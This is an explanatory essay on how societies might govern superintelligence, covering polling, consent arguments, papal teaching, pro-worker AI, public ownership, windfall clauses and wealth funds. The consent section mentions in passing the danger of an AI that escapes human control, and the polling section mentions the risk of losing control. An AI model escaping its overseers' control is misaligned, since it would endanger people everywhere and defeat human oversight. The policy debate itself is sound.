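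The result is strong evidence that few Americans want an unrestrained race, but weaker evidence that most want a permanent ban, because the 64 per cent includes everyone who would accept superintelligence once it was safe. The institute also campaigns for restrictions, and its question didn't mention the benefits that waiting might delay. Pollsters could test opinion more fairly by telling half the respondents that a ban could delay cancer treatments, telling the other half about the risk of losing control, and comparing their answers.

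In October 2025 the institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that the statement was too vague to turn into policy. It doesn't specify who would judge the consensus or how to measure the buy-in. It may also be impossible to prove that a machine is safe before anyone builds it, although researchers could first test whether their methods work reliably on weaker systems.

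### Consent from customers and voters

The demand for public buy-in is a demand for consent. Torres (2026) makes the same demand in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, which accuses AI companies of talking about democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent. The argument is that nobody may expose others to a grave danger without their permission, that the companies themselves say superintelligence could be such a danger, and that the public hasn't given permission. Large benefits don't answer this argument, since a surgeon needs a patient's consent even for an operation that would probably save her life.

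Defenders of the companies can reply that people already give some consent through markets and elections. Rainie and Anderson report that 65 per cent of American adults had used a language model in the past week, and most presumably did so voluntarily. Elected governments could ban superintelligence development but have chosen not to. They also approve railways, power stations and vaccines without every citizen's agreement, because requiring unanimity would stop nearly everything.

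The market half of this reply is weak. Someone who pays for help with her emails agrees to that service, not to whatever the company builds next with her money. She also can't agree on behalf of people who never bought it, just as a chemical factory's customers can't accept the fumes on behalf of its neighbours.

Elections are a better source of consent, because they bind both buyers and non-buyers. But a legislature that passes no law may be undecided, or afraid of well-funded opponents such as the election fund that Andreessen's firm helped to launch. American voters also can't consent for Kenyans, who would be in equal danger from an AI that escaped control. A ban has a similar problem, since patients who might have been cured haven't consented to the delay. The argument from consent therefore can't settle what to do about superintelligence, but it is a good reason for governments to decide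 openly and together instead of leaving the decision to whichever companies are ahead.

### Pope Leo XIV and the labour question

Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is a formal letter on Catholic teaching about safeguarding the human person in the age of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, according to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of industrial workers. Soon after his election in 2025, Leo XIV told the cardinals that he took his name partly because AI raised new questions about human dignity, justice and labour, as industry had in Leo XIII's time.

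*Rerum Novarum* gives a reason to doubt the claim that markets provide consent. Leo XIII defended private property and rejected socialism, but he denied that a free bargain is always just. He wrote that a worker who accepts very low pay because no employer offers more is a victim of force and injustice. The same could be true of a clerk who can't afford to lose her job right away and so agrees to train the AI that will replace her.

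In January 2025, under Pope Francis, two Vatican departments warned in *Antiqua et nova* that a few powerful companies controlled most of the main uses of AI, and called this a serious ethical concern. A supporter of competitive markets could also accept this criticism of concentrated power.

### AI that makes workers more valuable

Some economists want companies to build a different kind of AI. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford argued that engineers, executives and governments are too eager to imitate human abilities. A worker loses bargaining power when a machine can replace her, but becomes more valuable when it lets her do something new. He imagined an inventor in ancient Greece automating every job that existed at the time. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but no vaccines, aeroplanes or telephones, because most progress since then has come from doing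 new things.

Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company where AI suggested replies for more than 5,000 customer-support workers to use. The workers resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour with the AI, and the least experienced improved most, apparently because they picked up the best workers' habits from its suggestions.

To encourage such tools, Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson proposed in *Can we Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023) that the American government fund research on them, give workers a say in how employers use AI, and stop taxing labour more heavily than machines. Suppose a worker can do a task for $100 and a machine can do it for $110, before tax. If the tax is 25 per cent on labour and 5 per cent on machines, the worker costs the employer $125 and the machine $115.50. The employer will choose the machine even though it uses more resources.

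The main objection is that a tool that helps workers may later replace them. The support company's best employees taught its AI, and a better version could answer customers without them. Equal taxes would correct the employer's choice in the example, but they wouldn't save the worker's job if the machine's price fell to $50. So this approach is most useful while AI still can't do the work without people.

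### Publicly owned AI

A government could also pay for AI and decide what it is for. A public laboratory would own computers, train models and let schools, hospitals and small companies use them at cost, which would limit what private companies could charge. Switzerland has tried this on a small scale. Two of its public universities and its national supercomputing centre released the model Apertus in September 2025, along with its training data and methods.

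Public ownership changes who controls the technology but not necessarily how they use it. A government might want AI for surveillance or weapons, and a state laboratory could race against foreign ones as recklessly as a company. Public ownership would also be expensive. By Tunguz's estimate, Anthropic's computing contracts alone cost at least seven times the roughly $9 billion a year that the United States spends on the National Science Foundation. A public model could help a school without being the best, but it couldn't stop private companies from developing superintelligence.

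### Sharing the profits

Other schemes leave the companies in private hands and share out the money. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2020) proposed a "windfall clause", a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of any extremely large profits. In one illustrative version, the company gives away nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output. It gives away 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of everything above that.

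If world output is $120 trillion, a company with yearly profits of $3 trillion would owe

1% × $1.08 trillion + 20% × $1.8 trillion ≈ $371 billion

That is about $45 for each person on Earth. A company like today's Anthropic would owe nothing, so it might agree, but it would be most tempted to break its promise when the money arrived. OpenAI made a similar promise when it capped investors' profits, and it dropped the cap once the investors wanted something else. A clause that courts could enforce would be stronger, unless the company had grown more powerful than the courts.

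A public wealth fund gives people a stake from the start. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman proposed an American fund that would collect 2.5 per cent of large companies' value every year, payable in shares, and 2.5 per cent of the value of private land. The fund would pay every adult citizen. After ten years of such a tax, a company's original owners would hold about 78 per cent of it, and less than half after 28 years.

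Alaska has run a smaller fund on its oil revenue for decades and pays residents a yearly dividend, often between $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend hadn't reduced employment overall, though more people worked part-time. The fund has also given Alaskans a reason to favour oil production. A public that lived on AI dividends might likewise oppose safety rules that reduced its payments. An American fund would pay nothing to people in other countries, even if they had lost their jobs to AI.

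### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now heads Microsoft's AI division, proposed a different kind of superintelligence, a "humanist superintelligence" that he said would always serve people and stay within limits. He wanted systems for particular problems, such as medicine and clean energy, rather than one unbounded and highly autonomous system. His proposal resembles Drexler's collection of bounded services, and it would address the public's greatest hope for AI without requiring a machine that does everybody's work.

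Microsoft already had an early medical example, a diagnostic system it had tested earlier that year on difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. The system was right up to 85 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a group of experienced doctors. The doctors were at a disadvantage because they had to work without colleagues, reference books or AI.

The main difficulty is keeping to the limits when competitors don't. Customers often prefer an AI that can act alone, as Branwen argued against Drexler. A medical system that reads research, plans experiments and orders supplies would already need fairly general abilities. Under Suleyman's proposal, no outside body decides when a system has become too autonomous. Microsoft also stood to profit from a less limited superintelligence through its large stake in OpenAI.
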